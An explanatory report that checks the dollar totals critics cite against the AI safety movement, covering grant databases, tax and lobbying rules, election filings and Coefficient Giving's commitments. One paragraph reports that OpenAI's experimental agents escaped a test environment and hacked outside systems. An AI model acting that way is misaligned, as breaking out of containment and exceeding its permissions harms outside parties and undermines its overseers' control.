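# How accurate are the dollar figures used to attack the AI safety lobby?

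## Who says AI safety is backed by billions, and what do they claim?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. The people who do it work at university groups, think tanks, nonprofits and AI companies. Some run experiments on AI models or test them for dangerous abilities. Others draft rules for governments, run fellowships for newcomers to the field, pay reporters to cover AI, or campaign for slower development. Many of the nonprofits depend on a small number of rich donors. Since 2023, critics have used this dependence to argue against the whole field, usually citing a large dollar total. The best-known totals range from $500 million to $43 billion.

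Much of the money comes from people with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Early causes included malaria prevention and the welfare of farm animals. AI safety became a major cause later, particularly among "longtermists", who give high priority to protecting future generations from catastrophe (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Many effective altruists also took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI could do both great good and great harm.

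A few donors turn up in nearly every account of the money:

- Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supply most of the money of Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025.
- Jaan Tallinn was an early employee of Skype.
- Vitalik Buterin created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.
- Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of effective altruism's biggest benefactors until FTX collapsed in 2022. A fraud conviction followed.

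The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Some critics argue that the donors' charities promote regulation that would favour a company in which the donors hold shares.

### From a Politico report to the White House

The money became a political issue in October 2023. Bordelon (2023) reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The sums were modest. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later put the funder's seed money for the Horizon Institute, which placed fellows, at $2.9 million. Bordelon's concern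 was that the fellows were close to the people writing AI rules and, in his account, steered them towards apocalyptic risks, potentially at the expense of other problems and to the benefit of the leading AI companies. A few days after Bordelon's report, Lazzaro (2023) described the funder in a Fortune newsletter as "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

By 2025 the AI industry had political money of its own. In August Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs (political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates). Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. An offshoot, Build American AI, followed two months later. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that it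 would run issue advertisements in favour of federal rather than state regulation. In November David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI and crypto czar, blamed public distrust of AI on a billion dollars of effective-altruist money. By April 2026 Sacks had left that post and started an AI super PAC.

The argument intensified in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into outside systems. A week later more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. On 8 September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in a series of posts that drew 173 million views in under three weeks. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks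 containment* (2026), millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction, and that some put the chance of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent.

The Trump administration answered within days. Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. A Defense Department account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Under Secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks, by now an outside adviser, again attacked what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The administration says it objects because the safety movement's worldview would make the United States fall behind China. Forlini adds that there is a tactical motive, since attacking effective altruism can discredit the wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation.

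Later that month, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that they had obtained a memo circulating in the White House. The memo's writer, a political adviser to Trump from outside the government, claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of the movement's founders. Amodei denies being a member, and Anthropic has tried to distance itself from the movement. A Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company also told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous".

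Supporters of AI safety asked who was paying for the criticism. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and found that much of the September campaign came from accounts with ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future and similar groups. Johnston is an advocate of AI safety, and a search for the most vocal accounts doesn't show whether they coordinated or simply agreed with one another. He also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, and he concedes that many safety groups are well funded and deserve scrutiny.

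### The claimants and their figures

Most of the totals in circulation go back to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote a book on the public backlash against technology companies and writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. Her main subject is the media. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026), for instance, criticises a documentary for treating prominent predictors of doom as the equals of leading computer scientists. Her first published funding total, in December 2023, was half a billion dollars. In February 2024 she was the guest on the podcast episode *Follow the Funding of AI Doom* (Howell and Jarvis, 2024), whose hosts spoke of "hundreds of millions in funding". Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a follow-up to Bordelon's report, had already described the Washington network as "financed by hundreds of millions of EA dollars".

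Weiss-Blatt's total then grew, partly because she broadened what it covered. In a post on X, she said the half-billion summary had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, and that the "bigger picture" was over $1 billion. In October 2026 she raised the total to nearly $3 billion. She has mapped hundreds of organisations that work on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and argues that they form a "top down" movement. In *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, says the reality is "more fragmented and less sinister". Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks of AI and sees enormous potential in the technology.

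Sacks took the $1 billion figure from Weiss-Blatt's research. The $43 billion figure comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the Bull Moose Project, a populist conservative advocacy group. The report's summary combines money donors have given with a much larger amount they have promised, and it treats effective-altruist donors and the people behind Anthropic as one network. The New York Post covered the report the week it was released, alongside an interview with the executive director of Build American AI, according to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*.

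Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) bases its figure on the expected stock-market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose employees and founders have pledged shares to charity. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* calculates a price per article by reporters whose salaries come through Tarbell, a journalism fellowship that the newsletter traces to Moskovitz's money.

| Date | Claimant | Figure | What the claimant says it measures |
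|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Weiss-Blatt | $500 million | Effective-altruist funding of the "AI existential risk" ecosystem |
| Late 2023 | Politico | "hundreds of millions" | Effective-altruist money behind a network of congressional and agency staff |
| February 2024 | Howell and Jarvis | "hundreds of millions" | Funding behind AI safety organisations that spread fear of AI |
| 2025 | Weiss-Blatt, in Roytburg | More than $1 billion | Donors' spending on efforts to study or mitigate existential risk from AI |
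| November 2025 | David Sacks, in Roytburg | $1 billion | "Propaganda money" that turned Americans against AI |
| About 1 May 2026 | Bull Moose Project | $43 billion | A "pipeline" of $5.9 billion already deployed and $37.8 billion publicly committed |
| About 1 May 2026 | New York Post, in Pixel Envy | $5.9 billion, with $37.8 billion more pledged | What "doomers" have been spending, and what is to follow |
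| August 2026 | Pirate Wires | "well over $100 billion" | Future "philanthropic dry powder" from shares in AI companies |
| October 2026 | Weiss-Blatt | Nearly $3 billion | Her newest total for existential-risk funding |
| Undated | The Dossier | $7,600 | Cost per story of AI coverage by Tarbell-funded reporters |

### What the critics call the money

In the rows for 2025, the same billion dollars is used to make two different claims. Weiss-Blatt's billion is funding for work on existential risk, including mathematicians' salaries as well as campaigners'. Checking it means listing the grants, deciding which recipients belong on the list, and adding up the amounts. Sacks called the same billion "propaganda money", which is a claim about what the money bought and how it affected public opinion. To support that, even with a perfect list of grants, he would need to show how much of the money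 paid for persuasion and that the persuasion worked. The polls he cited show that Americans are far gloomier about AI than Chinese respondents are, but they don't show why.

A third, narrower claim is that the money is spent on lobbying. In everyday speech, a lobby is any group that wants to sway policy, and by that definition a think tank that publishes on AI rules is part of the AI safety lobby. In US law, lobbying means particular kinds of contact with lawmakers and officials, along with the work that supports that contact. Organisations above certain thresholds must report what they spend on it. A reader who hears that a billion dollars backs the AI safety lobby can easily think that a billion dollars is spent on lobbying, which could be wildly false even if the billion-dollar backing is real.

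The Bull Moose Project separates what the donors have "deployed" from what they have "committed", and most of its $43 billion is only committed. A commitment is a promise, often over many years, and the donor may not yet have chosen who will receive the money. The Pirate Wires figure is even further from actual spending, because it depends on share prices after listings that had not taken place when the article came out, and on what thousands of newly rich employees then decide to do with their money.

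The accounts also differ on whose money it is and what it is for. The Bull Moose summary describes a political and philanthropic machine that serves "left-of-center causes" in general as well as an agenda on AI. It counts $611 million of political giving, nearly all of it to Democrats, and names Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings among the funders. The New York Post presented the same $5.9 billion as evidence that "doomers" were spending a fortune. Its readers would naturally assume that the money had gone on warnings about AI.

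Some critics complain about influence, so they hardly need a total. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, accuses the movement of a premeditated effort to build public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Wang's evidence is mostly career histories, conference talks and political donations. One of the few large sums is $17.9 million that Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund gave to the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. Page Hedley, a leader of one of the two nonprofits that helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*, was later a director at Longview. FTX had collapsed more than a year before Hedley held that job, so the grant shows a link between institutions but is weak evidence of who paid for the letter. Bordelon's original complaint was also about influence, and it involved little money because salaries for a dozen or so well-placed fellows do not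 cost much.

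## What does each kind of public record count?

Anyone checking a funding total can use four kinds of American public record: funders' online grant databases, nonprofits' annual tax returns, federal lobbying reports, and political committees' election filings. The same money rarely appears in all of them. A grant to a university laboratory will be in the funder's database and on a tax return but not in a lobbying report. Spending on an advertisement against a congressional candidate will be in the election filings but probably not in a grant database. None of these records has a category for "influence", so a critic who wants to measure it has to choose which amounts to count.

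### Grant databases

Coefficient Giving and some smaller AI safety funders voluntarily publish databases of their grants, and each decides which grants to list, how soon, and under what heading. A typical entry gives the recipient, the amount, the date of the award and a short description of the purpose. It usually doesn't show how much of the award the funder has paid so far, or what the recipient did with the money. The databases also omit grants that the funders keep private and gifts that their donors make through other channels.

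The easiest mistake with these databases is to read a commitment as a year's spending. If a foundation promised a think tank $3 million in 2024, payable in three equal yearly parts, the database would list the full $3 million under 2024. Someone who treated each year's entries as that year's spending would overstate 2024 by $2 million and understate each of the next two years by $1 million. The errors cancel over the three years if the foundation pays everything it promised. But if a funder's giving is growing, its total commitments to date stay higher than its total payments.

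The foundation's tax return makes it possible to separate the two. Private foundations, which are charities that usually get their money from one person, family or company, file a return called Form 990-PF with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF*, a foundation lists the grants it paid during the year on one line and the grants it approved but has not yet paid on another. The invented grant would look like this:

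| Where the grant appears | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder's grant database | $3m | – | – | $3m |
| Form 990-PF, paid during the year | $1m | $1m | $1m | $3m |
| Form 990-PF, approved for future payment | $2m | – | – | $2m |
| Form 990-PF, grants expense if the foundation books promises | $3m | – | – | $3m |
| Think tank's income if it books promises | about $3m | – | – | about $3m |

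A reader who adds the "paid" and "approved" lines over the three years gets $5 million from a $3 million grant, because the $2 million approved in 2024 is counted again when it is paid in 2025 and 2026. Accounting methods also affect the figures. Many nonprofits use the accrual method, which records money when someone promises it. A foundation that uses this method can report the full $3 million as a 2024 expense in one column of its return, but a separate column for charitable payments must include only the cash paid that year. The IRS has a charity that uses the accrual method report a multi-year grant in the year it is promised, at its present value (the amount discounted for the wait). The think tank therefore appears to have had a windfall in 2024 and nothing from the grant afterwards. Critics and defenders could give very different figures by quoting different years, even though each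 quoted the return correctly.

A rich person's public pledge to give away a fortune someday does not appear on any of these lines, because no foundation has yet approved a grant.

### Tax returns

Private foundations file Form 990-PF whatever their size. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) require most other tax-exempt groups to file the full Form 990 if they took in at least $200,000 during the year or held at least $500,000 in assets at the end of it. This rule applies to both 501(c)(3) public charities, such as a typical research institute, and 501(c)(4) advocacy groups. Smaller groups can file a shorter version, and those that normally take in $50,000 or less need only send an electronic postcard.

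Some recipients of AI safety money don't file public returns. State universities are generally exempt, so a grant to a laboratory at one of them appears only in the giver's filings. Foreign groups with little American income are mostly exempt too. Individuals and ordinary companies don't file public returns of their giving, so a personal donation to a charity appears only as part of the charity's total income.

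A Form 990 lists a group's income, spending and assets, the pay of its senior people, and, on a separate schedule, its grants to American organisations and individuals. The form has no line for AI, so a think tank with programmes on AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons reports one budget for all of them. Counting that whole budget as AI safety money will produce too high a total.

Donors' names are the largest omission. A private foundation must publish its full return, including the schedule that names its contributors. Public charities and 501(c)(4) groups may withhold those names. Researchers can often reconstruct part of a public charity's donor list from the returns of foundations that funded it, but they can't identify individual donors this way.

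The returns are also slow. A group whose year ends in December must file by 15 May of the following year, but can get an automatic extension on request. For 2025, efile990's *IRS nonprofit filing rules* put the extended deadline at 16 November 2026. A grant made in early January 2025 could therefore have stayed out of the tax records for more than 22 months. Returns for calendar year 2026 aren't due until May 2027, so a 2026 total stated today can't have come from them.

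Tax returns invite double counting. Suppose a donor gives one dollar to a private foundation. The foundation grants the dollar to a fund that specialises in AI safety. The fund passes it on to a charity, and the charity pays a researcher with it. Now someone adds up the records:

- The foundation and the fund each report a dollar of grants, which makes $2.
- The foundation, the fund and the charity each report a dollar of income, which makes $3.
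- The researcher received $1.

The overlap remains in IRS filings because, with narrow exceptions, the IRS forbids a group to file a consolidated return that includes another organisation's figures, so each one reports the same dollar separately. A list that includes both the FTX Future Fund's grant to Longview Philanthropy and the grants Longview made with it, for example, counts some of the money twice. Counting at a single point in the chain avoids the error, using either what the original donors paid out or what the charities at the far end spent. The two figures won't match exactly in a given year, since funds keep some money back and pay their own staff.

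### How tax law separates grants from lobbying

A private foundation may not earmark money for lobbying, and it owes a tax on the amount if it does, but it may give general support to charities that lobby. The IRS (2004) explained in a letter to a charity that a grant is "earmarked" if there is a written or oral agreement that the recipient will use the money for lobbying. Without such an agreement, the recipient may spend general support on any part of its work. In an example from the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a charity tells a foundation that it spends a small part of its effort trying to change a state's mental health laws. The foundation may still make the grant, and it owes no tax even if the charity later uses that money to lobby the legislature.

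A foundation's grant for a particular project can't exceed the part of the project's budget that isn't for lobbying. If a $500,000 project on AI legislation budgets $100,000 for lobbying, a foundation may give up to $400,000. The IRS's *Specific project grants* applies this limit to each year of a multi-year grant, and the foundation can measure the yearly amount either by what it paid that year or by dividing the grant equally across the years.

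Critics can fairly reply that money is interchangeable. A foundation that covers a charity's rent and research salaries frees other donors' money for lobbying. The rule against earmarking doesn't prevent this, but a cap limits how much the charity may spend on lobbying, regardless of who provided the money.

Public charities can choose between two ways of applying that cap. By default, lobbying must not be a substantial part of what a charity does, and the law attaches no percentage to "substantial". The alternative is the expenditure test, which a charity can choose by filing a one-page form. Each slice of its yearly spending on its charitable purposes then carries a fixed allowance. The rates in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* work out as follows:

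| Slice of yearly spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed on the slice | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 | $175,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 | $225,000 |
| Next $15.5 million | 5% | $775,000 | $1,000,000 |

A charity's lobbying allowance stops growing once it spends $17 million a year. The share of its spending that may go to lobbying therefore falls from about 6 percent at that level to 1 percent at $100 million.

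A lower limit applies to grassroots lobbying, which means urging members of the public to press lawmakers about legislation. Political Law Briefing (2026) puts this limit at 25 percent of the overall allowance, so no charity under the test can spend more than $250,000 a year on grassroots lobbying without penalty. A charity with a budget of $5 million could spend $400,000 on lobbying in total, including at most $100,000 on grassroots lobbying.

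These rates determine how much of a given sum of charitable money can legally go to lobbying. If donors gave $1 billion in one year to 200 charities that each spent $5 million and had all chosen the expenditure test, the charities could together spend $80 million on lobbying without penalty. If the same money went to 2,000 charities that each spent $500,000, the limit would be $200 million, the maximum under any division of the money. These figures are legal limits and don't show how much lobbying AI safety groups actually report.

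A charity that exceeds its lobbying limit owes a 25 percent tax on the excess. It risks losing its exemption only if its lobbying spending over a four-year period exceeds its total allowance by more than 50 percent. The Treasury regulation that FindLaw reproduces includes an example of a charity that exceeded its limit in three years out of four. The charity spent $420,000 over the whole period against an allowance of $355,000, so it was 18 percent over and would keep its exemption under this test.

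The tax definition of lobbying is also narrow, covering only attempts to influence legislation. In its 2004 letter, the IRS told the charity that the lobbying restrictions don't apply to contact with executive branch officials about regulations, and that foundations may themselves publish nonpartisan analysis or give technical advice to a legislative body. Federal agencies write many of the rules on AI. The Commerce Department, for example, issues the export controls on AI chips, and a foundation can pay people to press the department for tighter controls without that money counting as lobbying under tax law.

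None of these spending limits apply to a 501(c)(4). The IRS allows such a group to make lobbying its sole activity, as long as the legislation relates to its purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service (2010), 501(c)(4) groups may also take part in election campaigns if this is not their primary activity, whereas 501(c)(3) groups may not campaign for or against candidates. A private foundation can give to a 501(c)(4), but it has to forbid the group from using the grant for lobbying and collect reports on how the money was spent. Money for unlimited lobbying therefore has to come from other sources, such as individuals who give up the tax deduction.

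### Federal lobbying reports

The Lobbying Disclosure Act defines lobbying differently from tax law. Its definition covers contact with members of Congress, their staff and certain senior or politically appointed executive officials, as well as the research and planning behind that contact. Contact about a regulation can count as lobbying under the Act, although it doesn't under tax law.

Lobbying firms must register, and so must organisations whose own employees lobby. The thresholds are in the Clerk of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), which the Clerk issues jointly with the Secretary of the Senate. An organisation has to register once two things are true:

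- It has an employee who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20 percent of their working time on lobbying over a three-month period.
- It spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter.

A firm must register for any client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying, if one of its people meets the same 20 percent test. Registered firms and organisations report within 20 days of the end of each quarter, so lobbying reports are far more current than tax returns. The amounts are rough because filers give a good-faith estimate to the nearest $10,000, so a firm that earned $5,700 from a client reports $10,000.

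The act is fairly thorough about the activities it covers. If a registered organisation's chief executive flies to Washington for one meeting with a senior official, the organisation has to count the plane ticket, a share of the executive's salary, and the cost of the assistant's time preparing the talking points.

But the 20 percent test lets a good deal of lobbying go unregistered. The Clerk's guidance gives the example of a law firm where one lawyer meets officials but spends only 15 percent of her time for a client on lobbying, while another spends 25 percent but meets no officials. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm doesn't register for that client, no matter how much it earns. A small AI policy group could stay off the register in the same way by spreading its meetings across several researchers.

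Public campaigns are a larger gap. In another of the guidance's examples, a company that wants a bypass around a city hires one firm to help write its lobbying plan and another to place advertisements telling citizens to contact their representatives. The company must report the cost of the plan but not the media fees. A multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for or against an AI bill could therefore be almost entirely missing from the lobbying reports, whether an AI safety group paid for it or an industry group such as Build American AI. The act also doesn't cover lobbying of state legislatures, which have written many of the AI bills the two sides fight over.

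Lobbying totals also leave out most think-tank work. Research counts as lobbying only if its author intends it, while preparing it, for use in lobbying contacts. A paper on AI licensing written for publication doesn't meet that test, even if congressional offices read it. The totals also exclude the salaries of the fellows Bordelon wrote about. The act treats anyone who functions as an employee of a congressional office as part of its staff, so a fellow there receives lobbying contacts rather than making them. Critics are right that a low lobbying total doesn't prove that a movement has little influence in Washington.

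The reports also include little information about donors. A registrant must name any outside organisation that gives more than $5,000 in a quarter towards its lobbying and also helps plan or supervise that lobbying. The registrant doesn't have to name a funder that only gives money.

These omissions make lobbying totals understate influence, but adding reports together can also count the same money twice. Suppose a charity spends $60,000 in a quarter on its own lobbyists and pays an outside firm $40,000. The charity must report $100,000, including the firm's fee, and the firm reports the same $40,000 as income, so adding the two reports gives $140,000. Leaving out every firm's report would miss some spending, because a client with no lobbyists of its own files nothing and the firm's report is the only record. Double counting can also occur with trade associations, because a company must report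 the share of its membership dues that goes to lobbying and the association reports its own lobbying spending.

Two registrants' figures may not be comparable. Charities, trade associations and companies may choose to report by the tax-law definition of lobbying, and those that do must include their state and grassroots lobbying. A box on each report shows which definition the registrant used. Each registrant also gives one dollar figure for the quarter, however many subjects it lobbied on. A technology company that lobbied on taxes, privacy and AI doesn't report how much it spent on AI, so treating its whole total as AI lobbying overstates the industry's spending on AI lobbying.

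Even tax returns can count the same lobbying money twice. A public charity that makes grants, unlike a private foundation, may earmark money for lobbying within its own lobbying limit. Alliance for Justice's *How can foundations support policy change* says that the giver and the recipient then both report that money as lobbying on their Forms 990.

### Federal Election Commission filings

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) collects reports on money in federal elections. Independent expenditures pay for messages for or against a candidate that a group doesn't coordinate with any campaign. A group that raises funds for them has to register as a super PAC soon after it passes $1,000 in a year (within ten days, according to the government-relations firm MultiState). The super PAC then reports its income and spending monthly or quarterly and names each individual who has given more than $200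 in a calendar year.

Election spending becomes public faster than anything else in these records. A super PAC that spends $10,000 or more on a race must report it within 48 hours. In roughly the last 20 days before an election, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. The super PAC then reports each of these expenditures again in its next regular filing. If it spends $50,000 on an advertisement in early October, anyone who adds up both reports without removing the duplicate will count $100,000.

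Transfers produce a second kind of double counting. When one super PAC gives $10 million to an affiliated one, both list the $10 million as income. A network's total has to leave out payments between its members, and it should separate money raised from money spent.

FEC filings don't record why someone gave. A donor who funds AI safety research may also give millions to a party because of abortion or taxes. The Bull Moose Project's total for political giving can therefore be accurate but still be a poor measure of spending on AI policy. To link a contribution to AI policy, a researcher needs other evidence, such as a super PAC's stated purpose. FEC records also don't cover state elections.

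A 501(c)(4) can spend money on federal elections without becoming a political committee, but it must file its own report with the FEC once its independent expenditures pass $250 for a given election in a calendar year. Larger sums must be reported sooner. These reports show what the group spent but rarely who paid for it, since donors who give for the group's general work usually stay anonymous. When a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the super PAC names the 501(c)(4) as its donor, and public records generally don't identify the 501(c)(4)'s own donors. The AI industry's supporters can use this route as easily as AI safety donors can, so published election totals may omit the original source of money on either side.

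## How much has the largest funder spent on AI safety?

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. As of September 2026, it expected to commit more than $1 billion that year, and it had committed $352 million in August, about as much as in all of 2025. These figures come from *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post by the head of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking in those two fields. They are commitments, so some of the money will reach recipients in 2027 or later.

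The three years add up to more than $1.5 billion, about two-thirds of it from 2026. A total for this funder that was roughly right in December 2025 was therefore far too low nine months later.

In March 2026 Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the funder's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year, because staff time was short and helping to start new organisations takes more of it per dollar than renewing old grants. But later that spring the AI staff expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. They gave that forecast in a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, and warned that millions of dollars would probably sit in an account for another year for each grantmaker the funder failed to hire.

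Coefficient has since shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Its grants have also become larger. Most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks, a category that includes biosecurity as well as AI, date from 2026.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety commitments | $168m | $351m | over $1b expected |
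| Technical safety research | $46m | $157m | – |
| Remainder of the AI commitments | $122m | $194m | – |
| Biosecurity | $30m | $65m | over $150m by September |
| All causes | roughly $670m | over $1b | see below |

The technical figures and the 2025 total for all causes come from Berger's letter. The remainder was calculated by subtraction, which is valid only if the letter and the September post count grants the same way. The 2024 total for all causes is inferred from Berger's statement that giving grew by more than 50 percent in 2025.

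### What the totals cover

Coefficient Giving describes the portfolio behind its AI figures as "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding". That description omits AI policy, the work critics complain about most. A year earlier, Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) listed governance and policy as one of the AI programme's three lines of work, alongside technical research and capacity building (the funder's name for field-building). So either the September description is loose shorthand for the whole programme, or the $351 million excludes the policy grants.

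The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts about $400 million in 2025 grants that Coefficient has published from two of its funds. That is $49 million more than the funder's own figure. The difference could be policy grants, but it could also be grants on other subjects, since one of the two funds covers catastrophic risks in general.

The bulletin's count also leaves out unpublished grants. It lists 226 grants in all for 2025, while Berger counted more than 200 for technical safety alone. If both counts were complete and used the same dates, the other 25 or so grants would have to average nearly $10 million each, which seems unlikely. It is safest to treat $351 million as a minimum for 2025. With policy included, the total could be somewhat more than $400 million.

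Coefficient Giving mostly recommends grants, and the donors it advises pay for them. Good Ventures is the largest of these donors, so listing it and Coefficient as separate donors counts a lot of money twice. In 2025 Coefficient also directed over $200 million from other donors, across all causes, so calling the whole amount Moskovitz's money overstates his share. But the totals leave out what he gives personally, including his political donations.

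### How much goes to research, training and policy?

The funder's grants database doesn't directly show how much it has spent on AI safety. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy's database sorted grants by focus area, but it had no field that separated technical work from policy. A few amounts were blank, including one for research on AI safety and complexity theory at the University of Texas at Austin. Some field-building grants were listed under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", so a search for the AI label alone would have missed them. The list is also long, at more than 570 grants according to Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* fund page.

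The technical share is the easiest to estimate from Berger's figures. The $157 million for technical research in 2025 is 45 percent of the funder's own AI total and 39 percent of the bulletin's higher total. The share was 27 percent in 2024, so technical research grew much faster than the rest of the AI funding.

To divide the rest, someone has to read the grant descriptions. A simple method is to put each grant entirely into the category that its description mostly fits. Applied to seven grants from 2025, worth $109 million together, it gives this result:

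| Recipient | Amount | Category | Why it might be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | $36.6m | Technical | – |
| FAR.AI | $28.7m | Technical | Also pays for fellowships and a governance team |
| MATS | $23.6m | Field-building | Fellows do research, some of it on governance |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5m | Policy | – |
| Epoch AI | $4.1m | Unclear | Studies trends in AI, which serves researchers and policymakers alike |
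| GovAI | $3.0m | Policy | Also builds up a research community |
| London Initiative for Safe AI | $1.6m | Field-building | Classified by the funder's label alone |

Among the five grants outside technical research, field-building gets 58 percent of the money, policy 33 percent and Epoch the remaining 9 percent. If the same proportions held for all the non-technical money, field-building would make up about a third of the funder's AI commitments in 2025. Policy would make up about a fifth, or a quarter with Epoch included. That would put policy between $65 million and $100 million.

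This estimate is weak because it relies on a small, non-random sample of seven grants. Nearly all the field-building money in the sample went to MATS, a training programme that mentors fellows in technical research and governance. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* lists the two-year grant. The wiki reproduces the funder's grant descriptions, but it marks this entry as having failed a source check. The estimate also has no separate category for security work, and it assumes that the official total includes policy grants. If the total excludes them, they would have to be added, and all the shares would change.

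FAR.AI is the hardest of the seven to classify. According to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, its three-year grant pays for a larger technical team, an internship and fellowship programme, and a governance team, but the description doesn't say how much goes to each. Some of the grant is policy money, so a defender would be wrong to count none of it, but a critic who counted all of it would wrongly triple the policy total in the table, from $14.5 million to $43.2 million.

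Other recipients mix their work to a lesser extent. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* describes a group that both studies AI governance and helps build that field. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* is much clearer, since the recipient is a think tank that works on AI policy, standards and international governance.

Open Philanthropy has itself defined policy work broadly. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* listed every grant it had made at least partly in the hope of affecting AI governance, and described scholarships and career advice as part of that work. By that definition, much field-building is policy spending. This gives some support to critics who count field-building and policy spending together, though it doesn't make a scholarship a lobbying expense.

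### Where the 2026 money went

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Its statement, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, divides the grant into a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Nearly a third of the $160 million may therefore never be paid. The base includes a small budget for grants to other groups, and that money could be counted twice.

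Redwood Research is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. It already had a grant of $36,566,000 from November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Redwood studies AI control, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to get around its overseers.

Epoch AI, which publishes data and forecasts on AI progress, is to get $68 million over three years. Its previous listed grant, in Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*, was $4.1 million over two years. Epoch also had other support from the same funder, so comparing only these two grants would overstate the rise in yearly funding as elevenfold. Coefficient Giving describes the new grant as more than double its support for Epoch over the previous four years, so that support can't have averaged more than about $8.5 million a year.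 The real rise is closer to threefold, which fits the funder's statement that Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity.

| Recipient | Headline amount | Term | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution, base only | $108m | three years assumed | $36m |
| Resolution, with the conditional part | $160m | three years assumed | $53m |
| Redwood Research | over $70m | two years | over $35m |
| Epoch AI | $68m | three years | about $23m |

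The three-year term for Resolution is an assumption, because Coefficient's post doesn't give one. If it is right, the $298 million announced works out to between $94 million and $111 million a year. The 2025 grants are also smaller when expressed per year. FAR.AI's $28.7 million is about $9.6 million a year, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's $11.5 million is about $5.8 million.

To estimate the effect on the funder's overall total, suppose that Coefficient committed exactly $1 billion in 2026 and paid every grant in equal yearly parts, starting in the year of the commitment. Recipients would get about $676 million in 2026 if all its grants since 2024 ran for two years, or about $506 million if they all ran for three. Real grants vary in length, and many small ones probably last a year or less, which would raise the 2026 payments. Even so, those payments are probably several hundred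 million dollars below the year's commitments. In this rough model, $450 million to $500 million would still be due in 2027 even if the funder made no new grants.

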